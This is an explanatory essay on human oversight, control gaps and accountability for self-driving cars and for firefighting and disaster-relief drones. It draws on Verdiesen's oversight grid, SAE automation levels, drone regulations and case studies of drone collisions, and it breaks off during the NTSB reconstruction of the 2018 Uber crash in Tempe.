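# Human oversight and control gaps in autonomous vehicles, firefighting drones and disaster relief drones

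## Control, oversight and accountability, and how to look for gaps in them

Automated vehicles and drones carry out tasks, such as driving across a city or searching a stretch of forest, for some length of time without a person at the controls. People are still involved. Engineers build and test the machines, authorities decide whether to permit them, somebody sets the destination, somebody may be watching a screen, and investigators go through the records after an accident. This whole arrangement is usually called human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system, in which one or more people monitor the system and step in when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it.

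When a car, firefighting drone or disaster relief drone chooses its own actions, what still lets people control it, and who has to answer for what it does? These questions come from research on weapons. Ilse Verdiesen, whose doctoral work the Royal Netherlands Army supported, and her supervisors Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum built a framework for finding gaps in human control over autonomous weapons. In 2020 they suggested trying it on these civilian fields. Here, a control instrument is any rule, procedure, device or role that lets people set, steer, stop or check what an autonomous system does. A control gap is a phase or level of operation with no working control instrument.

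### What the machine does and what is left to the person

The usual starting point for road vehicles is *J3016* (2021), *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, published by SAE International, an association that writes standards for the vehicle industry. It defines six levels, which differ in how they divide the work between person and system, including the fallback (what takes over when the automation cannot continue).

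| Level | The system, while switched on | The person | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or brakes in an emergency | Drives | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, corrects | Driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving, in set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request | The person, who becomes the driver |
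| 4 | Does all the driving, in set conditions | Rides as a passenger, if on board | System |
| 5 | Does all the driving, wherever a human driver could cope | Rides as a passenger, if on board | System |

The set conditions might be a city centre at low speed, or motorways in heavy traffic. From Level 3 upwards, the person no longer has to watch the road, but a Level 3 system still needs a qualified person to respond when it issues a request to intervene. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, by itself, so a passenger who ignores its alerts has not failed at a task the design depends on. The robotaxis of the American company Waymo are Level 4 vehicles (Božović, 2026, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*). Level 5 remains very hard to achieve.

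An SAE automation level applies to the feature that is switched on, so the same car can run at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 4 in a car park. The level describes the role that the design assigns to a person, whatever that person is actually doing. In SAE International's example, someone who has adaptive cruise control on and has stopped watching the road is still the driver. An investigator therefore can't treat the level as evidence that anybody was paying attention. The level also doesn't settle who is liable, since SAE International presents the levels as technical descriptions without legal force.

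Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, looked at how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels of driving automation and found that what the taxonomy offers doesn't match what these people understand and need. They also concede that it is hard to propose a clearly better scheme. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions* (2021), the international version of the standard, is scheduled for revision.

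Outside road traffic, people more often describe the human role by its place in "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the machine waits for a human decision before it acts. A person is on the loop when the machine acts without waiting but somebody watches and can overrule it. A person is out of the loop when the machine, once started, acts with no further human involvement. Verdiesen's dissertation, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), recounts a five-step scale for weapons that fits these terms fairly well. In the first three steps the human is in the loop, and either picks the target, chooses among targets that a program suggests, or approves the program's choice. In the fourth step the program selects and attacks targets under a supervisor who can abort. In the fifth the program works from goals that people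 set beforehand.

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe one person's relation to one decision at one moment, so they fit whole machines badly. If a drone finds a hot spot in a forest and waits for permission to drop water, the human is in the loop. If it drops the water by itself while a pilot watches the video and can abort, the human is on the loop. If the radio link then fails, the same flight may continue with the human out of the loop. The human's role also varies by decision in a Level 4 car. In an example from SAE International, the car stops in front of a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The assistant is in the loop only for that decision. This is remote assistance, in which the car's own system keeps driving. In remote driving, a distant person brakes, steers or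 accelerates in real time, and SAE International does not count this as automation.

A human in the loop can also have very little control. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to international weapons talks on the operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strike the system recommends, exercising hardly any judgement. More generally, Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer needs both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the power to carry it out. An organisation that gives people the responsibility without that power creates an illusion of control, which a check that only counts the humans in the loop would miss.

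Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, or how far a system depends on a person (such as whether an operator can override it), from indirect control, or how far people can trust the system's performance. They found opposing approaches in American policy. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive requires room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Transportation's main guidance on automated vehicles no longer assumed a human driver, though some states still required safety drivers. People therefore have less direct control over a driverless car, and much depends on indirect control through testing and approval before the trip and any consequences for the company if the trip goes wrong.

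### Answering for what happened

That last part is a matter of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the word to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an inspectorate, can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

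Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability, without the last element, consequences. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even one that the forum never imposes, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He avoids the word "sanction" in his definition because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still be very effective in securing redress. For example, a robotaxi company that publishes its crash figures on a website is transparent, but it becomes accountable when a regulator can question the figures, judge them, and restrict the company's permit.

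Control is broader than accountability. Bovens argues that it means having power over conduct, including through orders, directives, financial incentives and laws, which work in advance and don't oblige anyone to explain anything. A map boundary loaded into a drone and a stop button are both controls, but neither produces an account of anyone's conduct. Accountability is a form of control that looks backwards, and it influences behaviour mostly because people who expect questions adjust what they do. It can't stop a car that is already moving towards a pedestrian. Accountability can also exist without the power to intervene, since a company might answer fully, and pay, for a flight that nobody could have stopped.

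Bovens had European officials in mind, but one of his difficulties carries over to machines almost unchanged. He calls it the problem of many hands. When many people contributed to an outcome, outsiders struggle to find out who should answer for it. A driverless car has plenty of hands behind it: the sensor supplier, the programmers, whoever approved the route, the remote assistant on shift. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, which spares it the search for a guilty individual. Or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution. Bovens thinks the second course morally far better, but it needs records that show who did what, and with automated systems the existence of such records is one of the things in doubt. (Philosophers also dispute whether some harms done by autonomous machines leave nobody responsible at all.)

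### Control without a hand on the wheel

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in 2013. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. Researchers have applied to vehicles the version that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018, which has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person, among those who design or interact with it, who has a proper technical and moral understanding of those actions.

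When a self-driving car passes a school as lessons end, the town, the parents and the passengers all have a reason to want it to slow down, because children may run into the road. If the car slows when children gather on the pavement, it tracks that reason. If it holds the posted speed limit because its designers gave it no way to detect a crowd of children, tracking fails, even with somebody in the driver's seat. Tracing requires a person, perhaps the engineer who wrote the speed rules or the manager who opened that street to the fleet, who understood how the car would behave there and recognised that they would have to answer for it. If a firm's engineers know the car's limitations but consider the choice of streets the manager's responsibility, and the manager has never heard of those limitations, the firm fails the tracing condition even if its cars have never hit anyone.

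Neither condition requires a human at the controls. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) treats the core of the concept as the idea that people can control a system they are not operating. This idea is attractive for driverless cars, but such control is hard to check. Calvert concedes that the concept does not yet give explicit enough guidance for use in practice.

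Verdiesen goes further and argues that meaningful human control is not enough. Different disciplines mean different things by control. In engineering and in the military, the word implies the ability to directly cause or prevent an outcome, which nobody has over an autonomous weapon after launch. She also objects that the attempts she reviewed to put the concept into practice all deal with the interaction between human and machine and leave out the institutions that supervise both. This second objection seems right about the three weapons-related proposals she discusses, but it fits the work on vehicles less well. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, include governments among the parties that must play a part, along with drivers, occupants and designers, though a list of parties doesn't show when each of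 them can act.

### The oversight grid

Verdiesen's Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, or "oversight grid" for short, has three layers, which she adapted from a model of cyberspace. The technical layer covers the inside of the system, the socio-technical layer covers the interaction between people and the system, and the governance layer covers the institutions around both. Crossing these layers with three phases (before, during and after use) gives nine cells, each with its own requirement. A drone ordered to stay inside a boundary on a map can serve as an example.

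In the technical layer, the drone must first be able to receive the right input, which here is the boundary. During the flight, a feedback mechanism must compare what the drone is doing with what it should be doing, so that it turns back at the edge. After landing, it must be technically possible to check whether the drone stayed inside and to understand the process that led it where it went, which requires a log even if the flight went perfectly.

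The socio-technical layer is about the operators. Before the flight, they need to know what the drone can and cannot do and set suitable limits. For example, an operator who doesn't know that the drone's position drifts near cliffs will draw the boundary too close to the village. During the flight, they must be able to interact with the drone and understand what it is doing well enough to supervise and redirect it. This is operator control during use, the middle cell of the grid. Afterwards, they must be able to inspect and assess the drone's behaviour so that they can account for it.

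In the governance layer, the people involved may never see the drone. Before use, institutions have to settle who will answer to whom, and supervise in advance. After use, a review must give some forum the power to demand an account and to impose a sanction if the account is unsatisfactory. The cell between these is for live institutional oversight, in which a body independent of the operator watches the system while it runs and can act. Verdiesen reviewed the academic literature on control and found no mechanism for this cell.

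She then filled in the grid with the instruments the Dutch armed forces use for conventional weapons, which provides an example of a completed grid.

| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process, run by the military itself | Evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller, who can exercise different levels of control over a weapon's release | After-action report, which goes to the public prosecutor |
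| Technical | Control setting of the weapon | Guidance of some missiles in flight; most weapons have none | Damage assessment |

The cells depend on one another. Without input, the feedback mechanism has nothing to compare, and without usable output, the operators have nothing to base their account on, which leaves the later review with little to examine. If no independent body watches during use, leaving the governance cell empty, no outsider can confirm the operators' later reports, and the forum has to judge them largely on their own evidence. In the Dutch case, a review's findings often fail to reach the next mandate, possibly because a national government conducts the review and the UN or NATO writes the mandate.

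### Where the gaps appear

Accountability can fail at each of the same three layers. A technical accountability gap exists when people cannot retrieve information about the machine's decisions, so even a willing and expert operator cannot give a meaningful account of them. In a socio-technical accountability gap, a specialist could interpret the available information, but the operators lack the skill, knowledge or motive to do so. In a governance accountability gap, the operators could explain themselves, but no institution presses them to. These gaps need different remedies, because better flight recorders do not help operators who cannot interpret the recordings, and training does not help if no institution asks operators for an explanation.

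When Verdiesen applied the completed grid to an autonomous weapon instead of a conventional one, she found problems in two cells, both in the column for use. The first was operator control. The weapon has what she calls executive autonomy, meaning that people set its goal and it chooses the means, and operators have no instrument for controlling the particular actions it takes to reach that goal. The second was institutional oversight during use. The targeting process fills that cell, but the military runs it and no independent institution monitors it.

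The first of these findings depends largely on a definition. Verdiesen adopts a definition of autonomous weapons from Dutch advisory bodies, under which human intervention cannot stop an attack after launch. Such a weapon will necessarily show a gap in operator control. Cars and civilian drones are not defined this way, and many of them have a stop button, a pilot or a remote assistant. Whether the middle cell is empty for them is an open question of fact, and the answer could differ between two companies that run the same kind of vehicle. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum also expected trouble with partly autonomous systems, because speed and complexity may keep a supervisor from intervening effectively, even one who formally has full power to do so.

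The finding about live institutional oversight does not depend on that definition, so it applies more readily to other settings. Gaube and colleagues propose one form of such oversight, a layer of compliance oversight in which people monitor a system's task in real time and intervene to enforce regulations and contracts. Their example is a compliance officer in the hospital that uses the system. Such an officer may well be useful, but works for the organisation under scrutiny, which is the same shortcoming that Verdiesen found in the targeting process.

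### How far to trust the grid

In her dissertation, Verdiesen applied her framework only to the deployment of an airborne autonomous weapon in a tactical military setting, and she writes that it is unclear whether it generalises to other areas. She showed it to experts, presented it to fellow researchers and published it in peer-reviewed journals, but she did not have time to validate it in a structured and rigorous way. For future work, she again suggests trying it on autonomous vehicles and on drones for firefighting and disaster relief.

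"Use" is also harder to define for a civilian service than for a weapon with a single mission. A robotaxi fleet runs day and night for years. If a regulator suspends its permit after a crash, the suspension comes after the trip but during the life of the service, so it can fill a different cell depending on whether "use" means the trip or the service. A filled cell may also contain an instrument that does not work, such as a supervisor with too many screens to watch. The definition of a control gap includes the word "working" because a grid that records only whether an instrument exists would miss such failures.

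Nobody seems to have published a version of the grid for cars or civilian drones. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) studies military surveillance drones. The remedy it develops checks a flight against set criteria before take-off and after landing, but does not monitor the flight itself. Work on vehicles has mostly used the concept of meaningful human control instead. Calvert, Johnsen and George build on that concept, and a white paper from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF explains tracking and tracing to manufacturers, road authorities and regulators. For civil drones, *Towards regulating human oversight* (Nawaz, 2025) examines the European Union's rules on operation, design and traffic, and identifies regulatory challenges for human oversight in them. The grids below for cars, firefighting drones and relief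 drones are therefore a new application that Verdiesen and her colleagues have not checked, and any gap in them could come from a fault in the grid as well as from the field itself.

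## Drones flown by a pilot on site: the first rules for fires and disasters

The easiest civilian case to place in the oversight grid is a small drone flown by a pilot who stands nearby and watches it. The pilot fills the middle cell, operator control during use, much as a driver does in an ordinary car. The first rules for civilian drones assumed one trained pilot and one aircraft in sight, and fire services and relief organisations built their procedures on that assumption. These procedures later carried over to self-flying systems, along with some weaknesses that had already appeared under human pilots.

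### One pilot, one aircraft

In June 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which sets the American rules for civilian drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Rupprecht Law's *FAA Part 107*, a guide by an aviation lawyer, lists the main limits: drones must stay within line of sight, below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and under 100 miles per hour.

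The pilot needs a certificate. Candidates must be at least 16 and pass a test on airspace, weather and the regulations, but they don't have to take a flight test. Each flight has one certificate holder as remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it, so there is little doubt about who is accountable first if something goes wrong. A pilot needs special permission to fly two drones at once. After a serious injury, or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, the pilot must report to the FAA within ten days.

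The line-of-sight rule requires the pilot, or a visual observer working with the pilot, to be able to see the drone throughout the flight with no aid except glasses or contact lenses. They must see it well enough to know where it is and which way it is heading, and must watch the surrounding air for other traffic. Pilots of crewed aircraft avoid one another partly by looking out of the window, but a drone has nobody on board to do this, so the person on the ground does it.

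The height limit adds a safety margin, because aeroplanes away from towns and airports normally stay at least 500 feet up. Firefighting aircraft and rescue helicopters often work much lower, so over a fire or a flood the margin disappears and safety depends on the lookout and the radio.

In September 2017 a drone hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near Hoffman Island, New York. Werfelman (2018), in *'Incomplete Knowledge'*, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, attributed the collision to the drone operator's failure to see and avoid the helicopter because he had deliberately flown the drone out of his sight. He had only a vague idea of the regulations. Requiring pilots to keep their drones in sight is a form of control that works only if they know the rule and choose to follow it.

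The FAA can waive many of the limits, including the sight rule, for an operator who shows that the flight will be safe by other means. It also sometimes replaces common waivers with general permissions. Flights at night or over people needed a waiver until FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) allowed both without one under certain conditions, which helps search teams working at night. Ordinary waivers take weeks, so the FAA has a faster process for emergency flights of "special governmental interest". A fire department or an organisation supporting one can use it to get permission within hours to fly in closed airspace or beyond sight.

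The Code of Federal Regulations' *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) still contains the sections on the pilot certificate, night flight and line of sight. In late 2026, these sections are the ordinary rules for a small drone flown by hand, while newer rules cover flight beyond the pilot's line of sight and one pilot supervising many drones.

### The European categories and a worked risk assessment

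European Union Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020 and is still in force in late 2026, sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. In the open category, the operator needs no permission for the flight, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay in sight and below 120 metres, keep away from crowds and drop nothing. The certified category is for the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, and involves approvals like those for crewed aircraft. Flights in between are in the specific category, where the operator normally has to submit a risk assessment to the national aviation authority and wait for authorisation.

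The usual method for this is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common drone rules, published version 2.5 of SORA in 2024. SORA scores the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft separately, then combines the two scores into a level from I to VI. The level determines how much the operator has to prove.

Suppose a company wants to map flooded farmland for an insurer. Its drone has a wingspan of 2 metres and a top speed of 30 metres per second, and will pass behind a ridge, out of the pilot's sight. The area has fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. At that density, a drone of this size and speed has a ground risk class of 4. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so ten times as many people would add one point. If the company can show that an evacuation has removed about nine people in ten, it may lower the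 class to 3.

Air risk has four classes, from a (hardly any chance of meeting a crewed aircraft) to d (a busy airport's airspace). The drone will stay below 120 metres in uncontrolled airspace over countryside, which is class b. The company then looks up the level:

| Final ground risk class | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
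| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Ground class 3 and air class b give level II. (Above ground class 7, the flight belongs in the certified category.) SORA lists safety objectives for each level and sets how strictly the operator must meet them. At level II the company can largely declare its own competence, but it must support its operating procedures with evidence such as test flights. Because the pilot will lose sight of the drone, the company also needs a way to detect roughly half of the aircraft that might come close. If the drone stayed in sight, the pilot's lookout would be enough.

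Without the evacuation, the flight would be at level III. Near a busy airport it would be at level VI, no matter how few people were below. The air class is based on the traffic normally expected over farmland, but after a flood rescue helicopters may fly over the same fields all day. An authority that granted permission based on the ordinary class would underestimate the risk when the drone was most likely to fly.

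The EU's basic aviation regulation also exempts firefighting and search and rescue done for a public authority. Member states set the rules for these flights, unless they choose to apply the European ones. The insurer's contractor needs a SORA, but a fire brigade flying in the next field may follow quite different national rules.

### Who clears a drone to launch over a fire

When a wildfire breaks out in the United States, the FAA can close the air above it with a temporary flight restriction, a notice that specifies the area, range of heights, period and conditions for entry. Aircraft fighting the fire may enter under the direction of the official in charge. Some other aircraft may also enter, including medical and police flights, accredited news media and traffic using an airport inside the area, but hobbyists' drones may not.

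The rules for the firefighters' own drones come from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), through which federal, state, tribal and local fire agencies agree on common standards. *Standards for Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations* (NWCG, 2024) requires several permissions before a launch. The incident commander, who runs the response to the fire, or someone acting for the commander must approve the mission. The pilot also needs authorisation to use the airspace, under Part 107 or one of the special arrangements. If an aerial supervisor is on the scene, usually in an aircraft above the fire, the pilot must also get the supervisor's clearance by radio.

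The last of these steps adapts a procedure for crewed aircraft. Every wildfire has a traffic area with a radius of 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres). The pilot of an arriving aircraft calls the supervisor by the time the aircraft reaches the edge and may not come within 7 nautical miles until the two are in contact. Drones usually take off well inside both limits, so their pilots have to call from the ground. In NWCG's model exchange, the drone pilot gives a position and asks for a maximum height. The supervisor, circling 2,000 feet above that height, confirms that no other aircraft are in the area and clears the launch. A pilot who cannot comply with a clearance stays on the ground until an amended one arrives.

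If there is no aerial supervisor, the drone pilot and the other pilots coordinate directly with each other. In one of NWCG's examples, a helicopter waits on the ground until the drone has finished. If no other aircraft seem to be nearby, the drone pilot checks with the dispatcher and the incident commander, then announces the flight on the radio in case other pilots are listening. If a helicopter arrives during the flight, the drone pilot must answer its pilot's call. In NWCG's example, the drone pilot then brings the drone back and lands it.

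NWCG makes the drone's pilot and manager responsible for keeping it apart from crewed aircraft, to which it must always give way. Height alone cannot keep them apart because their ranges overlap. Helicopters work between the ground and 500 feet, and air tankers manoeuvre between 150 and 1,000 feet. The smallest class of drone may fly anywhere up to 1,200 feet, and the next class anywhere up to 2,500. Neither class carries a transponder, which would make the drone show up on other people's displays. Separation therefore depends on people talking to one another, and a drone is very hard for others to detect if its pilot is not on the radio frequency.

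An aerial supervisor who can refuse a launch is closer to live institutional oversight than anything in Part 107. The supervisor is independent of the drone crew but not of the incident command that ordered the flight.

Approved drones are built to return to their launch point by themselves if they lose the connection to their operator ("lost link"). The *UASP Interagency Aviation Mishap Response Plan Insert*, a checklist from the National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC), treats a drone that does not carry out this programmed return as a separate emergency, a "flyaway". The crew must then tell the aerial supervisor, nearby aircraft and people on the ground the drone's altitude, direction and remaining battery life.

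Under the NWCG procedure for loss of control, communication or visual contact, everyone clears the affected airspace and suspends air operations in the area until the drone's battery or fuel must have run out. For a small drone, this could mean up to an hour without water drops there. The largest contractor drones can stay up for 6 to 14 hours, and a fire crew seems unlikely to wait that long.

In aerial ignition, a drone drops small spheres that start fires, so that crews can burn off vegetation in a controlled way. People direct the drone closely. Two remote pilots take part, and a firing boss, who decides where to burn, stands next to the pilot at the controls and points to places on the screen. Even so, crews on the ground reported that the small, quiet aircraft was hard to keep track of. NWCG's remedy is for the firing boss to announce over the radio where the drone is lighting fires.

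After a mission, the pilot debriefs with the other air crews and files the required reports, including any to the agencies' shared aviation safety system. Each member agency decides whether to adopt the standards. NWCG (2025) announced an updated edition that April. In September 2026, the same clearance procedure was still on the group's website, in *Airspace Coordination*, under a notice that all NWCG publications were under revision.

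### A code of conduct for relief flights

A wildfire in the United States has an incident commander from the start, but after an earthquake abroad, aid agencies, companies, reporters and volunteers may all arrive with drones before anyone is in charge of them. Patrick Meier, who worked on technology for humanitarian aid, saw this in the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan in 2013. *Do no harm* recounts that he looked for a code of conduct and found none. He founded the Humanitarian UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle) Network, known as UAViators, and launched its Code of Conduct in March 2014.

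*You Are Following the Humanitarian UAV Network Code of Conduct, Right?* (Vota, 2016) reproduces the Code's 14 points. Under the Code, safety comes first, and teams should use drones only when nothing more effective is available. They must have legal permission, and if a country has no drone law, they should follow guidance from the UN's aviation agency, with the approval of the national authorities. Other points cover informing communities, protecting data and coordinating with local authorities. Teams must take responsibility, including liability, for any harm to people and property. They should also make their flights public where appropriate and share their evaluations.

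The April 2015 earthquake in Nepal was an early and hard test. The country had no clear rules for drones. The UN's humanitarian office asked all drone operators to coordinate through UAViators and register at the airport. At least 15 teams contacted the network, but many other pilots did not. Meier wrote on his blog, iRevolutions, in *Humanitarian UAV Missions in Nepal* (2015) that most of the problems would have been avoided if most drone users had followed the Code, but that the network "can't force anyone" to do so. Some pilots probably didn't know that they needed permission. Villagers were angry that visitors kept filming the same places without sharing the pictures or explaining what they were for. Even the cooperative teams didn't use the public map that the network had set up to show where they were flying.

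The government held much the same view. "Drones were an added burden for us," Home Ministry official Yadav Koirala told Reuters, in The Kathmandu Post's *Armed with drones, aid workers seek faster response to disasters* (2016). He complained that they flew everywhere and that the government got no feedback. During the response, Nepal banned all drone flights except humanitarian ones, which needed the Home Ministry's permission and the army's approval of each flight plan. Setting up this process took almost two weeks. The civil aviation authority also limited flights to 15 minutes, 100 metres in height and 300 metres from the pilot, which in effect required pilots to keep their drones in sight.

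In the months that followed, about 55 applicants received permits and about as many were refused, according to Nepali Times' *Eye in the sky*. The aviation authority and two ministries had to approve each application. A Home Ministry liaison officer had to accompany the operators, and the ministry confiscated several drones whose operators had broken the rules. The authorities did not grant UAViators' own application to map health facilities. Zoï Environment Network's *Drones in Humanitarian Action* (2018) reports that Kathmandu University and a local disaster committee, which applied together to map the damaged town of Panga, received permission within a week. The government may have found local applicants easier to hold to account, but their request also covered a much smaller area.

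The Code asks teams to explain themselves and put right any harm, but it doesn't name what Bovens calls a forum, someone who can question them, judge their answers and impose consequences. UAViators vetted the teams that approached it and kept pilots with fewer than 50 hours of flying experience on standby. This modest power affected only people who wanted to work through the network, and not, for example, a reporter who had never heard of it. CSFilm's *Bringing drones down to earth* attributes the network's difficulties to a lack of institutional clout. An aid agency could give the Code some force by writing it into contracts with drone teams. The agency would then be the forum, but it would have no power over pilots without contracts.

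In Nepal the state imposed the penalties, and it could refuse a permit or confiscate a drone. These measures worked, but they slowed down careful teams as well as careless ones. Meier thought drone teams might need something like the disaster programme of GSMA, the mobile phone operators' association, which had brought operators and aid agencies together and drawn up standard procedures. A colleague pointed instead to the international system for search and rescue teams, which classifies teams and has them sign up to agreed guidelines. During the Nepal response, a UN disaster coordination team took over as the link between drone operators and the army.

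The Code has been revised several times. More than 60 organisations took part in the first revision, which took two years, and guidelines on data, partnerships, conflict and communities followed in 2015, according to FAO's *Inviting Feedback to the 'Humanitarian UAV Update Code of Conduct'*. WeRobotics' *New! Fully Revised Code of Conduct on Using UAVs in Humanitarian Action* (2020) presented an update by researchers at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, the largest since 2015, with a final version planned for May 2021. The announcement describes fuller obligations on communities, partners and data, and draft guidelines for cargo drones, but does not describe a body to hear complaints. As of late 2026, the Code is still voluntary.

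### Two collisions in closed airspace

On 9 January 2025, Peter Akemann, a computer game developer, launched a small DJI drone from the roof of a car park in Santa Monica to see whether the Palisades fire had destroyed a friend's house. Several fires were burning around Los Angeles, and a temporary flight restriction prohibited drones near them. Akemann flew the drone about a mile and a half (2.4 kilometres) towards the smoke and lost sight of it. It then collided with a Canadian "Super Scooper", an aeroplane that scoops up water and drops it on fires.

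The impact left a hole about 3 by 6 inches in the front of the left wing and grounded the plane for four days, as Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) and AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) report. Nobody was hurt. The head of the Quebec government's air service, which owned the plane, told the court that a hit on an engine or the windshield could have killed the crew and people below.

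Akemann pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour count of unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, which carried a maximum of one year in prison. In September 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution for repairs to the plane and the rent Los Angeles County paid while it stood idle. He also received 30 days of home detention, according to KESQ's *Man Who Crashed Drone Into Super Scooper During Palisades Fire* (2025). The judge said he wanted to deter others.

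This was accountability in Bovens' full sense, with an explanation, a judgment and a penalty. But the flight restriction did not stop the drone, and the case depended on the FBI finding the pilot. According to the prosecutor, he did not admit that he owned the drone until agents had searched his home. His lawyer replied that the pilot hadn't known about the collision because he could no longer see the drone.

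In the second collision, on 7 July 2025, an authorised search and rescue drone struck a National Guard Black Hawk near Ingram, Texas, three days after the Guadalupe River had flooded. A flight restriction was in force, and Kerr County at first blamed a private pilot and called the collision "entirely preventable". The City of Kerrville corrected this about three weeks later, according to an editor's note in KPRC's *‘Entirely preventable’* (2025). Testimony to a state legislative committee had identified the drone and shown that it had flown too high and stalled.

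The drone belonged to the Texas state police. Adam Report's *Sikorsky UH-60 Black Hawk incident occurred on July 7, 2025, near Ingram* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the NTSB's text, describes substantial damage to the helicopter's tail rotor and the loss of the drone. The helicopter landed safely with no injuries. The police worked in teams of two, with one pilot flying while the other listened to the radio and watched the sky. If they heard aircraft nearby, they would lower the drone to 50 feet and wait. That afternoon they were steering the drone by hand to the start of a programmed mapping grid. They had not seen or heard any other aircraft when they suddenly lost the connection to the drone.

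To keep the aircraft apart, drones were to stay at or below 200 feet and helicopters at or above 400, unless a helicopter had a specific need to go lower. The drone pilot told investigators that this rule had been passed on verbally. An early local report, The Kerr County Lead's *Drone strikes helicopter carrying Kerrville city officials during flood recovery*, put the collision at 250 feet. If that is right, both aircraft were in the band between 200 and 400 feet that was supposed to separate them. The same report gave the drones' ceiling as 150 feet. This may be a reporter's mistake, but people can easily confuse limits they have only been told verbally.

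There was some coordination in Texas. DroneLife describes an official who kept a roster of the drone teams and checked their pilots' credentials while his operations centre worked directly with the FAA. These measures apply before the drones are used. In the drone pilot's account, an emergency operations centre assigned the mapping missions, but the pilot does not mention an aerial supervisor who cleared the launch, as NWCG requires on fires where one is present. Such a supervisor might have told the crew that a helicopter was coming.

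Both machines were flying as public aircraft, a legal class for government flights in which the agency does much of the checking of its own pilots and equipment. The NTSB can establish what happened and recommend changes, but it cannot punish anyone, and none of these accounts mentions a penalty for the drone crew or their agency. Still, without the legislature's hearing, the public might have kept blaming an unknown hobbyist.

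American authorities have since concentrated on detecting and stopping drones in flight. In October 2025 the Texas state police began fitting their helicopters with drone detection equipment to protect missions such as disaster response, according to Texas DPS's *DPS Deploys First in the Nation Drone Detection System* (2025). DroneXL (2026) reports that since 1 July 2026 certified state and local officers may also disrupt, seize or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat, a power that federal law had reserved for a few federal agencies. They may use only equipment on a federal list, and an unauthorised attempt can cost up to $100,000. Officers with this equipment might have stopped Akemann's drone over the Palisades fire if they had detected it in time. They would have had no reason to stop the drone near Ingram, because it belonged to the police.

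## The person in the driver's seat as backup, since 2016

Companies and lawmakers at first kept a person in the driver's seat of automated cars as a backup. Unlike a pilot who flies one drone by hand and is busy for the whole flight, this person might have nothing to do for hours and then have to prevent a crash within seconds.

The person in the driver's seat can have one of three jobs. A test safety driver is an employee who watches the road and corrects the mistakes of a system still in development. The employee must watch constantly until the system is ready, even if the company is aiming for Level 4. The owner of a car with Level 2 assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, has much the same task, usually without special training. A Level 3 driver only has to respond to requests to take over.

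Test drivers and Level 2 drivers therefore have to notice danger by themselves. At Level 3, the system has to detect that it is reaching its limits, and the driver has to return to the driving task in time.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo from Uber's self-driving division was driving itself on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. This was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car.

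The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still; at 3.9 seconds, moving along the next lane |
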